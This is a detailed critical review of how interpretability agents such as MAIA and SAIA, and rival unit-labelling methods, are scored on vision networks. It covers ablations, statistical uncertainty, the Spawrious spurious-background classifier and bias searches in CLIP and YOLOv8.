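Nobody knows the correct description of a unit in a trained network, so researchers often score a description by how well it foretells the unit's activation on new images. Rott Shaham and colleagues compared labels from three sources: MAIA, MILAN and human experts who used MAIA's tools. For each unit, the scoring has five steps:

1. **Write prompts.** GPT-4 receives one label, such as "intricate masks". It writes seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit strongly, such as a Venetian mask, and seven neutral prompts for unrelated pictures, such as a red bus.
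2. **Pool them.** The 14 prompts for each of the three labels go into a single pool of 42.
3. **Select.** Another instance of GPT-4 takes one label at a time and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. **Draw.** DALL-E 3 generates a picture from each prompt.
5. **Measure.** The researchers average the unit's activation over the seven best-fitting pictures, then over the seven worst-fitting ones.

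An accurate label should have a high positive average and a low neutral one.

Because the labels share a pool, one label can expose what another leaves out. Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 for any picture of a train or a dog and 1 for everything else, and the three labels are "trains", "dogs" and "trains or dogs". The pool might then contain 11 prompts about trains, 10 about dogs and 21 neutral ones. The full label gets a positive average of 8 and a neutral average of 1, a difference of 7. The label "trains" also gets a positive average of 8. But its seven worst-fitting prompts come from the 31 without trains, and 10 of those describe dogs. If the selector picks among them at random, the expected neutral average is

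$$1 + 7 \times \frac{10}{31} \approx 3.3$$

and the difference falls to 4.7.

The omission affects only the neutral average, so someone who compared only the positive averages would rate the two labels equally. Positive minus neutral is therefore the better summary, though it still depends on the selector, which might happen to pick no dogs.

If all three labels had missed dogs, the pool would contain no dog pictures, and "trains" would look like a complete label. The score therefore depends on the competing labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly distinguishes between labelling procedures and depends on them to produce relevant prompts.

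### Taking away one kind of image

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran three ablations on MAIA's tools, removing or replacing part of the system to find out how much that part contributes. One version could retrieve exemplars but not generate images, another did the reverse, and a third generated images with DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion v1.5.

They ran the ablation on the quarter of the units that human experts had also labelled, which is about 25 in each of three networks. The networks are ResNet-152, the image half of CLIP, and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The appendix gives positive and neutral averages under three headings. Each cell below shows the positive average minus the neutral one:

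| Network | "ImageNet" | "SD-v1.5" | "DALL-E 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 − 1.54 = 1.99 | 3.56 − 1.33 = 2.23 | 4.64 − 1.53 = 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.48 − (−0.37) = 1.85 | 1.98 − (−0.23) = 2.21 | 1.88 − (−0.27) = 2.15 |
| CLIP | 2.34 − 1.90 = 0.44 | 3.62 − 1.75 = 1.87 | 4.34 − 1.90 = 2.44 |

The "ImageNet" column must show the results for the agent with exemplars only, and it has the lowest difference on every network. This is evidence that experimenting with generated images improves the descriptions, at least by this measure. The improvement is large for CLIP but small for the other two networks when the generator is Stable Diffusion.

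It is harder to tell whether the photographs help an agent that can already generate images, because none of the three column headings identifies the full system, and two of them name only a generator.

If the columns follow the order of the three changes in the text, "SD-v1.5" is the agent without exemplars and "DALL-E 3" is the full agent with the better generator. The two columns then differ in both exemplars and generator, so the rise from 2.23 to 3.11 on ResNet-152 could come entirely from the generator, and there is no rise on DINO.

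Alternatively, "SD-v1.5" may be the full agent with its usual generator. Rott Shaham and colleagues separately list the full agent's results for all 100 units per network. Its neutral averages there are 1.33 on ResNet-152 and 1.75 on CLIP, exactly as in the "SD-v1.5" column, and its results by layer imply −0.22 on DINO, against −0.23 in that column. An agent with fewer tools would be unlikely to match all three. This is weak evidence, though, because the table covers only a quarter of the units, and even the full agent should give somewhat different averages on those. If this reading is right, the table has no column for an agent that only generates images, so it can't show what exemplars add.

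Both generator columns might also come from agents without exemplars, in which case the table leaves out the full system. On any of these readings, no two columns compare agents with and without exemplars while keeping the generator the same. Rott Shaham and colleagues state that neither reduced set of tools matched the full system's average accuracy. They may well be right, but a reader can't use the appendix numbers to confirm this for the agent without exemplars or to see how large the difference was.

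The sample of only 25 units adds to the uncertainty, and the table has no error bars. If the benefit of generated images varies between units with a standard deviation of 3, which is plausible when some activations are near 1 and others near 8, the standard error of the average benefit would be $3/\sqrt{25} = 0.6$. The difference of 0.24 between the "ImageNet" and "SD-v1.5" columns on ResNet-152 could then easily be chance, while the difference of 1.43 on CLIP would be more than twice the standard error.

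DALL-E 3 generates the test pictures for every version of the agent, and one version also uses it during the investigation. That agent can discover which words make DALL-E 3 draw something that activates the unit, and those words then score well on the test. Suppose a unit responds to diagonal stripes, and DALL-E 3 usually draws diagonal stripes for "regimental tie" but not for "striped tie". The agent would learn to prefer "regimental tie", even though "striped tie" might be just as useful to someone using another generator or looking through photographs. The improvement with DALL-E 3 may therefore overstate how much a better generator helps in general.

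The agent limited to photographs has the opposite problem. It gets no data on how the unit responds to generated pictures, but the test uses only generated pictures, so some of the agent's disadvantage may come from the test.

A cleaner comparison would give the agent exemplars alone, generated images alone, or both, with the same generator throughout and test images from a different source. It would also limit all three versions to the same number of experiments, since an agent with more tools might do better simply by running more experiments.

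### MAIA, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues also scored MAIA against other ways of labelling the same units. The main comparison covers 100 units in each network, except that human experts labelled only a quarter of them. These are the differences between the positive and neutral averages:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
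| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 0.64 | 2.15 (1.39 as printed) | 3.30 (2.20 as printed) |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

Two of the DINO figures need correcting because the printed averages don't follow from the results for individual layers. MAIA's neutral average appears as 0.54, but weighting each layer by its number of units gives

$$\frac{5(0.74) + 5(0.87) + 20(0.97) + 20(0.82) + 25(-0.81) + 25(-1.84)}{100} \approx -0.22$$

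This raises MAIA's difference from 1.39 to 2.15. For the human experts, the same calculation changes the positive average from 1.97 to about 2.75 and the neutral average from −0.23 to about −0.55.

MAIA does better than MILAN on all three networks, but this does not show that its experiments were responsible. MILAN writes its descriptions with a small captioning network from 2022, whereas MAIA uses GPT-4V, so the methods differ in the describer as well as the images. MAIA's exemplars-only version should help separate these differences, because it uses GPT-4V with only photographs. But on CLIP it scored 0.44, less than half of MILAN's 1.05. GPT-4V is unlikely to be that much worse than MILAN at describing photographs, so the gap more probably reflects the small subset of units or a different pool of prompts.

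CLIP-Dissect, a more demanding comparison, is a one-pass method that uses CLIP to find which concept on a fixed list best matches a unit's activations across a set of photographs. It generates no images, yet it scores slightly higher than MAIA on ResNet-152 and CLIP and much lower on DINO.

The comparison may also put CLIP-Dissect at a disadvantage. The first version of the MAIA paper reports exactly the same scores for MAIA, MILAN and the experts, but doesn't include CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect's labels were therefore probably matched with prompts from a pool written for the other three. If a label correctly named something the others had missed, few of those prompts would have produced pictures of it.

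These averages mostly reflect a few layers with high activations. On ResNet-152, the last group of layers has 30 of the 100 units but accounts for about 74% of MAIA's total difference. On DINO, one layer with 25 units accounts for about 83%. MAIA could do badly on most of the other units without changing its average much.

To address this, Rott Shaham and colleagues divided each unit's activations by its 95th-percentile activation before averaging. They did this only for ResNet-152 and CLIP, where the lowest possible activation is zero:

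| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0.65 |

MAIA is now slightly ahead of CLIP-Dissect on both networks, by 0.05 and 0.02. Without error bars, it is fairest to call this a tie. The experts did twice as well as MAIA on ResNet-152 but worse than MILAN on CLIP, which is hard to explain unless their quarter of the units was too small a sample for a stable average.

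On two of the three networks, CLIP-Dissect, which uses only photographs, did about as well as an agent that also runs experiments. This shows that experiments aren't always necessary for a good score, though it doesn't directly contradict the premise, which is about giving the *same* describer more images. CLIP-Dissect is also much faster. According to *CLIP-Dissect*, it can label every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

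### Units with a known trigger

Researchers can check a description of a constructed unit against what the unit was built to detect. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 such units from existing detection software. For a concept such as "tail", one model finds tails in an image and another outlines them. The unit returns the outlined region, and its activation is the first model's confidence. Some units respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

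The method follows FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues for testing interpretability methods on functions whose behaviour is known. The agent in that work explored the functions only through text, whereas MAIA could look at images. MAIA's exemplars for the constructed units came from CC3M, a large collection of captioned photographs.

Human judges saw the true concept and two descriptions of the unit, then chose the description that matched better:

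| Comparison | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| MAIA preferred to MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA preferred to human experts | 53% |
| Human experts preferred to MILAN | 83% |

The experts labelled only a quarter of these units, or about 21. Ten judges rated each comparison, giving roughly 210 judgments between MAIA and the experts. Even if every judgment were independent, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so 53% does not show that MAIA's descriptions were better. Rott Shaham and colleagues report a margin of 0.1 points, which is far too small for a sample of this size. MAIA's lead over MILAN is larger than a realistic margin of error.

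Constructed units are also easier than many real ones. They can represent only concepts that the detector recognises, which excludes edges and patterns such as the wheel-and-spoke shape shared by flowers and bicycle tyres. Their concepts came from the human descriptions used to train MILAN, so they are things that people notice in exemplars and should be unusually easy to find in a search that starts from photographs.

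The judges did not compare versions of MAIA that had different tools. Repeating the ablation on constructed units would show the researchers what each version had missed.

### Testing descriptions on photographs

Another experiment by Rott Shaham and colleagues avoids generated test images. Participants read a description of a unit and saw four sets of four photographs from ImageNet's validation set. One set activated the unit strongly, and the other three were random. The participants had to pick the strongly activating set, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. The experiment covered 25 units in each network, with ten people for each task:

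| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

The 95% margins are between four and six percentage points. MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's on all three networks, though the difference on CLIP is close to what chance might produce. This makes it less likely that MAIA's earlier lead came only from being tested on generated pictures.

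The experts' descriptions were better still, by 14 points on DINO. The experts had used the same tools as MAIA, including both kinds of image, so MAIA apparently didn't make full use of them. That fits poorly with the suggestion by Rott Shaham and colleagues that the agent is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them, since both seem to have mattered, at least in 2024.

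Like the first task by Borowski and colleagues, this test is fairly easy to pass with only a rough idea of what the unit responds to. It also omits CLIP-Dissect and the reduced versions of MAIA, so it can't show what the photographs contribute.

### A comparison across the whole range of activations

All of these tests concentrate on images that activate a unit strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked instead how well a description predicts activations across a whole collection of photographs. Their measure is the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the described concept:

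$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on photograph $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the concept appears in the photograph and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. A perfect match gives 1, and an unrelated description gives about 0.

This measure can reverse the ranking of two descriptions. In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, a unit has an activation of 5 on 20 curly-coated dogs, 3 on 80 other dogs, and 0 on everything else. All 15 exemplars will show curly-coated dogs. Pictures generated from the description "curly-coated dogs" will activate the unit more than pictures of dogs in general, so the narrow description will score higher in predictive evaluation. But its correlation with the activations is only 0.63, compared with 0.97 for "dogs", because it excludes the other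 80 dogs, which also activate the unit.

Measuring the correlation exactly would require people to check every photograph for the concept, which would cost about $600 for each description of a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to $0.72 by mostly showing people photographs likely to affect the result. They chose these photographs with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and corrected the calculation for the uneven sampling.

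The team also had to allow for mistakes, since their raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appeared in 50 of 50,000 photographs, a single rater would correctly report it in about 43 and wrongly report it in nearly 6,500. The team therefore combined two ratings per photograph with an estimate of how likely the concept was to appear. They did this once with the same low starting probability for every photograph and once with SigLIP's estimate for each.

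The study covered 100 units in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer. It compared MAIA with four other methods. INVERT chooses among labels that the dataset already has, and Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe a unit's top images. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. The table gives the average correlations:

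| Method | ResNet-50, same probability | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Transformer, same probability | Transformer, SigLIP | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

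MAIA came third overall, almost level with the two methods below it, and last on the ResNet-50. Standard errors are between about 0.01 and 0.02, so MAIA's gap to Linear Explanations is much larger than chance would explain, but its gap to INVERT is not. All the correlations are low, and even the best method's average of 0.195 implies that a typical description accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations.

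Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models had weak results because they focus on the most activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of the descriptions varies more from unit to unit. MAIA's prompt encourages specificity by requesting what *maximally* activates the unit and favoring "dogs running on the grass" over "dog". The correlation therefore measures something different from what MAIA was prompted to find.

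The researchers also have a stake in the comparison, because members of the team developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP, and so does part of the scoring. That version still came first when the team gave every photograph the same starting probability, though SigLIP had helped choose which photographs people saw.

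In an earlier automated comparison that used SigLIP instead of the raters, MAIA came sixth of eight methods on the ResNet-50 and fourth on the transformer, while MILAN came last on both. MAIA therefore still beats MILAN on a different measure, on other networks and with a newer language model (Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA with GPT-4o), but it does not keep its advantage over other methods that use only photographs.

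MAIA was also expensive. Describing 100 units cost about $65 for the ResNet-50 and $116 for the transformer, including second attempts for the roughly 10 and 20 units whose first run ended without a description. At the ResNet-50 rate, describing all 2,048 units in that layer would cost about $1,330. Models have changed since then, and an agent running on a local model could be much cheaper.

The ranking might be different for sparse-autoencoder features. Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods like MAIA to do better on these because each feature tends to respond to a single concept, so its most activating images are more representative of its behaviour.

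### What a score for the final answer leaves out

None of these scores shows how an agent reached its description. An agent that guessed correctly from the exemplars and then ran ten experiments that didn't change its answer would score the same as one that needed all ten.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in language models. The team, which includes one of MAIA's lead authors, studied circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain what each component does. Like an agent that starts from exemplars, it began with results the researchers had computed in advance, then designed its own experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component.

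The team compared the agent, which could request more experiments, with a one-pass version that received a fixed set of results. Another language model judged whether their explanations matched those that human researchers had published for six tasks, and the two systems performed about equally well. If vision agents behaved the same way, most of the benefit would come from the starting evidence and the language model, and little from later experiments. But circuits and vision units are very different, and the one-pass version received a wider range of results than a set of top images provides.

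Haklay and colleagues are also cautious about the scores because published explanations can be incomplete or debatable. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but on 150 new texts it attended most strongly to that position only 42% of the time. An agent that gave a more accurate description would score lower for disagreeing with the published one. For vision units, predictive evaluation and constructed units avoid this problem because neither treats a person's interpretation of a unit as the right answer.

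A language model may also have learned the answer in training. When the team asked Claude about one well-known circuit, it could list the components and their roles without running any experiments. A randomly chosen vision unit is much less likely to have a published description. Guessing is a greater concern, because a model shown people in formal dress might suggest neckties before testing anything.

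Haklay and colleagues tested whether their systems relied on the evidence by mixing the experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results. Performance dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mix was shuffled, so the systems were not answering from memory alone. With less shuffling, performance hardly changed, perhaps because the systems could still detect the pattern or because they had partly memorized the answer.

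The same idea could test how MAIA uses each kind of image. Researchers could shuffle the activations that the agent receives for its generated images and leave the real exemplars unchanged. If its descriptions remained just as accurate, the generated images would have added nothing to the exemplars. Researchers could also give the agent another unit's exemplars but the correct activations for its generated images. If its descriptions were still just as accurate, it would not have needed the exemplars.

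## Classifier outputs and features that co-occur in the data

Generated images should help an agent most when two features almost always appear together in its starting images, because those images can't show which of the two a unit responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried MAIA on such a case, a classifier trained on images that paired each dog breed with a particular kind of background.

### Dog breeds and their backgrounds

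The classifier is a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on a dataset called Spawrious. The dataset contains generated pictures of Labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds in settings such as snow, jungle, desert and beach. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against one kind of background. If most bulldogs appear in snow, for example, the network can classify them by detecting snow. The test pictures change the pairings, so a network that relies on backgrounds makes mistakes.

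The aim was to find the units that recognise a breed in any setting, then build a more reliable classifier from them. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. Record the activations of the network's 512 final-layer units on 2,534 validation pictures, which have the same pairings as the training pictures. Fit a sparse regression to these activations and keep the 50 units it uses.
2. Run MAIA on each of the 50 units and have it label the unit either "selective" for one breed or "spurious".
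3. Fit an ordinary logistic regression that predicts the breed from the selective units alone, again using the unbalanced validation pictures.
4. Measure the accuracy of this regression on the test pictures.

A sparse regression chooses weights $w$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log p_w(y_i \mid a_i) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations on picture $i$ and $y_i$ is the breed it shows. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, so raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer units in use. But the regression has little reason to prefer a bulldog unit to a snow unit, since both predict bulldogs well in these pictures.

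MAIA's exemplars have the same weakness because they came from the same unbalanced pictures. Fifteen bulldogs in the snow fit a bulldog unit and a snow unit about equally well, as in the earlier calculation with dogs on grass. To tell the two units apart, the agent needs pictures of a bulldog in the desert and a corgi in the snow. A bulldog unit responds to the first, a snow unit to the second, and a unit that requires both features to neither.

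MAIA often ran tests like these, generating images of all four breeds in several settings. When a unit's exemplars all had the same background, it checked whether the background affected the unit's response. The exemplars showed MAIA which background to change, though they couldn't establish whether that background mattered.

Under MAIA's prompt for this task, a unit is selective only if it responds to a single breed, "even at lower magnitudes of activation", and does so across settings. If the agent is unsure, it should choose "spurious". But the prompt also keeps MAIA's rule of updating hypotheses only after higher activations, and an agent following that rule would ignore a weak response to a second breed.

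### What the accuracy figures compare

MAIA labelled 22 of the 50 units selective. The table compares them with other choices of units:

| Choice of units | Number of units | Pictures used for the fit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 512 | Unbalanced | 0.731 |
| Sparse regression | 50 | Unbalanced | 0.779 |
| Sparse regression | 22 | Unbalanced | 0.757 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | Unbalanced | 0.705 ± 0.05 |
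| MILAN's descriptions | 23 | Unbalanced | 0.786 |
| GPT-4V's one-pass descriptions | 23 | Unbalanced | 0.690 |
| MAIA | 22 | Unbalanced | 0.837 |
| Sparse regression | 147 | Balanced | 0.830 |
| Sparse regression | 22 | Balanced | 0.865 |

The units MAIA chose scored higher than any other selection made using only unbalanced pictures. Using fewer units doesn't explain this, since the sparse regression with 22 units scored eight points lower. However, the regression that picked the 50 candidates before MAIA examined them had already raised the score from 0.731 to 0.779, nearly half of the total improvement over the original network.

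The closest comparison in this table is between the GPT-4V row, which uses exemplars alone, and the MAIA row, which adds experiments. Both use GPT-4V as the vision-language model, the same 50 candidates and almost the same number of selected units. Adding experiments raised accuracy by 14.7 points. MILAN also works from exemplars alone, but with a different describer.

GPT-4V's choice was no better than a random one. That makes sense if the exemplars give little evidence of whether a unit needs the background. Every picture in Spawrious shows a dog, so GPT-4V could easily mention a dog in its description regardless of what activated the unit.

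It is harder to explain why GPT-4V did worse than MILAN, a much weaker describer. Some of the gap may be chance. If the ±0.05 in the table is the standard deviation among the 100 random choices, two such choices would typically differ by about 0.07. The gap between MILAN and GPT-4V is 0.096, which isn't much larger. MAIA's lead over GPT-4V is about twice the size of that gap, so it is less likely to be luck, but it is still based on one selection by each method.

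Besides the experiments, these two rows differ in their selection criteria and prompts. GPT-4V described each unit's exemplars, and the researchers kept the units whose descriptions were about dogs and not backgrounds, so a unit that responds to both corgis and dachshunds could pass. MAIA's instructions required a single breed, and its prompt listed the four breeds and five settings in the training data. A fairer one-pass test would give GPT-4V the same list and criteria, then ask for a label from the exemplars alone.

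The table also has no row for an agent that runs experiments without exemplars. Such an agent might have done well here, because four breeds in five settings make only 20 combinations, and it could have generated all of them without first seeing what activated the unit. The experiment therefore supports adding experiments to exemplars, but it gives no evidence that exemplars help an agent that can already run experiments.

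### Why Spawrious suits the agent's tools

The exemplars in this experiment were generated images rather than photographs. The makers of Spawrious produced them with Stable Diffusion v1.4, and MAIA generated its test images with v1.5. The researchers point out that the versions differ, but the two are closely related, so their images probably have much the same style and texture.

A network trained on Spawrious has learned only from generated dogs, and MAIA's test pictures look like that training data. This removes the usual doubt about whether a unit responds to generated pictures as it would to photographs. The prompt also helped by telling the agent to avoid close-ups, people and anything else the network hadn't seen. MAIA's advantage over one-pass methods might well be smaller on a classifier trained on photographs.

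The last two rows of the table show results for balanced sets of only 320 pictures, and the better of them beat MAIA by 2.8 points with the same number of units. It would be simpler to skip the agent, use the same generator, Stable Diffusion, to make a few hundred balanced pictures from the list of breeds and settings, and fit the regression to those. Rott Shaham and colleagues didn't include this comparison. An agent is more useful when nobody knows in advance which features are confounded in the data, because then nobody can write that list.

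### Searching class scores for biases

Rott Shaham and colleagues also gave MAIA a task with no such list. The unit was one class output of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and MAIA had only the name of the class. It had to find settings in which the classifier gave images of that class a lower score, or show that the classifier scored one part of the class higher than the rest. In the prompt, the researchers suggested looking for differences by gender, ethnicity, context and breed, among others.

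In this search, a finding is often a low score, so a badly generated image can produce a false finding. If the agent asks for an image of a flagpole indoors and the generator leaves out the flagpole, the low score looks like a bias against indoor scenes. The agent has to check that the object is in the image before interpreting the score.

A low score can also come from a competing class if the score is a probability rather than a logit, and the paper uses both terms for the output. For example, if a picture shows a Labrador with a tennis ball, a high logit for ImageNet's tennis-ball class would lower the Labrador probability. An agent that sees only that probability might report that the classifier has trouble with Labradors at play.

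The researchers published example results for some ImageNet classes. For "flagpole", MAIA found that the classifier behaved uniformly on the pictures the agent tried. The researchers didn't measure how many of the reported biases were real or how many the agent missed, and they had no list of true biases to compare with. They call the experiment exploratory, describe it on their project page as a preliminary demonstration, and say that it finds only broad categories of failure. They warn that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence", so the flagpole result doesn't show that the classifier has no bias for that class.

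### SAIA's hypothesis tests and self-check

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later agent from an overlapping team, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA). It specialises in this kind of search and also tests its own conclusions. The user names an object, such as "vase", and SAIA looks for other attributes that affect how strongly a vision model recognises it. For example, one of the test models scores vases higher when they hold flowers.

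In the first stage, SAIA works much like MAIA. It writes Python code, tests several hypotheses and revises them. It can retrieve the 15 highest-scoring ImageNet images, but its prompt doesn't require it to do this first. Unlike the version of MAIA in the 2024 paper's appendix, SAIA can edit the images it retrieves. A sample program in its specification makes night, day and snow versions of the highest-scoring photograph.

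When the agent reaches a conclusion, the second stage begins:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 must show the object, but only the first ten should include the proposed attribute.
2. A text-to-image model, FLUX.1-dev, draws the pictures, and the model under study scores them.
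3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA returns its conclusion.
4. Otherwise, the agent reviews the results, writes new hypotheses and returns to the first stage.

The agent can repeat this for up to ten rounds, though most runs end after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour.

The real images continue to influence the search after the first hypotheses. In the fourth step's review, the agent sees the ten highest-scoring real images beside the 20 generated pictures, with all their scores, and has to look for patterns that the high-scoring images share. The prompt attributes the failed hypothesis to "a fellow scientist", perhaps to make the agent more willing to reject it.

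In one run, the agent SAIA concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The self-check didn't fully support this, because the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting directly with the bear. Classrooms and children tend to appear together, and SAIA had first picked the wrong one. It then narrowed its hypothesis to child interaction.

The self-check caught the error because some of the generated pictures contained one of the two features without the other. If every classroom picture had included a child holding the bear, and no other picture had, the two groups would have had very different scores and the wrong conclusion would have passed. The check shows that a description predicts the scores, but it can't rule out that the scores depend on another feature the generator always draws alongside the one described.

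### Test models with a known dependency

To measure how often SAIA finds the right attribute, its developers built 130 test models, each with one dependency they chose. One responds more strongly to red buses, another to ceramic vases, and a third to keyboards that someone is typing on. The dependencies fall into 18 types, including colour, material, setting and the age or gender of a person in the picture.

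Each test model combines two existing detectors. The first detects the object and returns a score $O(x)$ for image $x$. The second detects the attribute. If the first finds no object, the test model returns a low random score. If the detectors find both the object and the attribute, the model returns $O(x)$. If they find only the object, the model returns a reduced score, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls the reduction.

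The definition of $\alpha$ appears to contradict itself. It describes a reduction "by a multiplication factor of $\alpha$", which would normally mean a score of $\alpha\, O(x)$, so a higher $\alpha$ would reduce the score less and make the dependency weaker. But according to the next sentence, a higher $\alpha$ simulates a stronger dependency, and in the results 0.9 is described as harsh and 0.5 as soft.

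Suppose a bird detector depends on a beach and gives a certain bird a score of 0.8. Away from the beach, the score would be:

| Rule for a missing attribute | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\, O(x)$ | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| $(1-\alpha)\, O(x)$ | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Under the first rule, the dependency would be much harder to detect at 0.9, because removing the beach would barely change the score. The developers found the opposite. SAIA's descriptions, and even the correct ones, predicted the scores better at 0.9 than at 0.5. So the experiments almost certainly used the second rule:

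$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a low random score} & \text{without the object} \\ O(x) & \text{with the object and the attribute} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{with the object only} \end{cases}$$

The appendix labels the case with no reduction $\alpha = 1.0$, which fits the first rule, but it describes values up to 0.3 as a small reduction and values above 0.5 as extreme, which fits the second. The label is probably a mistake for $\alpha = 0$.

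### Results against other methods

The developers compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first, like MILAN, describes the highest-scoring images in a single pass. The second is an agent modelled on MAIA, with SAIA's tools and language model but no self-reflection. The third runs ten of these agents separately and keeps the conclusion that best predicts the model's scores. This tests whether repeated attempts work as well as self-reflection.

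The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the fraction of generated pictures that score as the description predicts. For each description, the evaluators generate ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. SAIA outperformed all three alternatives at both strengths of dependency, and its average predictiveness score rose over successive rounds towards that of the correct descriptions.

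However, this measure favours SAIA because it is almost the same test as the self-check. SAIA can revise a description after it does badly on generated pictures, while a one-pass method or a single MAIA-style agent can't. The group of ten agents gets a choice among finished conclusions, but no feedback to improve them. Scores should rise when an agent keeps working until it passes a similar test.

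A second measure avoids this problem by using the known dependencies. GPT-4 read the true dependency and two descriptions, then chose the description closer to it. When the dependency was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative (50% would mean no preference). SAIA's lead was smaller for weak dependencies. Self-reflection seems to help, but by less than one might infer from the graphs of predictiveness.

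The figures for the three alternatives are very close. SAIA's lead over one-pass descriptions was about the same as its lead over the MAIA-style agent, which suggests that the agent's experiments made its descriptions little more accurate than those based on exemplars alone. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4 didn't compare those two methods directly. But it fits poorly with the large gain from experiments on Spawrious. One possible reason is that ImageNet photographs show most objects in many settings, so an injected preference for red buses is easy to see in the top images, whereas the features in Spawrious occur together by design.

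Thirty of the test models reverse a common association. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, and one glasses detector to glasses worn by younger people. SAIA's descriptions of these models were less predictive than those of models with the usual associations, though they still improved from round to round. The developers think the language model's learned associations limited which hypotheses it generated.

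The photographs may also have contributed. The top images can only show that a dress detector prefers men if they include men in dresses, and ImageNet may have very few. Photographs that lack the attribute would then fill the remaining places, and the presence premise would fail for some of these models, whatever the agent expected. The developers didn't test the two explanations separately.

### Dependencies in CLIP and YOLOv8

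SAIA also examined two widely used models, a CLIP image encoder and a YOLOv8 object detector trained for autonomous driving. CLIP recognises a concept by comparing an image with a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA found that CLIP associates teachers with classrooms and scientists with traditional laboratories. YOLOv8 gave higher scores to pedestrians near crosswalks and to bikers seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

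Nobody knows the correct answers for these models, so the developers checked the findings on real photographs. They chose some that contained the attribute and some that didn't, then compared average scores. The table shows the average with the attribute minus the average without it:

| Concept | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05 | 0.25 − 0.23 = 0.02 |
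| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 − 0.16 = 0.06 | 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 − 0.21 = 0.06 | 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 − 0.32 = 0.03 | 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 − 0.33 = 0.21 | 0.49 − 0.07 = 0.42 |

All five differences have the expected sign on real images, and the developers call this strong support. That seems too strong a claim for CLIP, whose differences are all smaller on photographs. The one for wine glasses is only 0.01, and without error bars or the number of photographs, it isn't clear that such a small difference is meaningful.

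The differences for YOLOv8 are much larger on photographs, but photographs bring back the problem of co-occurring features. Pedestrians on a crosswalk might be closer to the camera than pedestrians elsewhere, and less likely to be hidden behind a parked car. Either would raise a detector's score even if the crosswalk had no effect. Editing a photograph to replace the crosswalk with plain road, without changing the pedestrian, would be a better test.

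Whether all of these features are spurious is also debatable. A teacher often looks like any other adult, so a classroom may be the best evidence that someone in an image is a teacher. But a self-driving car needs to detect pedestrians wherever they cross. SAIA's developers leave such judgments to the people who use the model.

### When the generator has its own biases

Image generators learn from photographs, so their pictures contain co-occurrences too. SAIA's image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. If a tie detector's score depended on the wearer being a man, an agent testing it would see high scores for nearly every tie and have no evidence that gender mattered.

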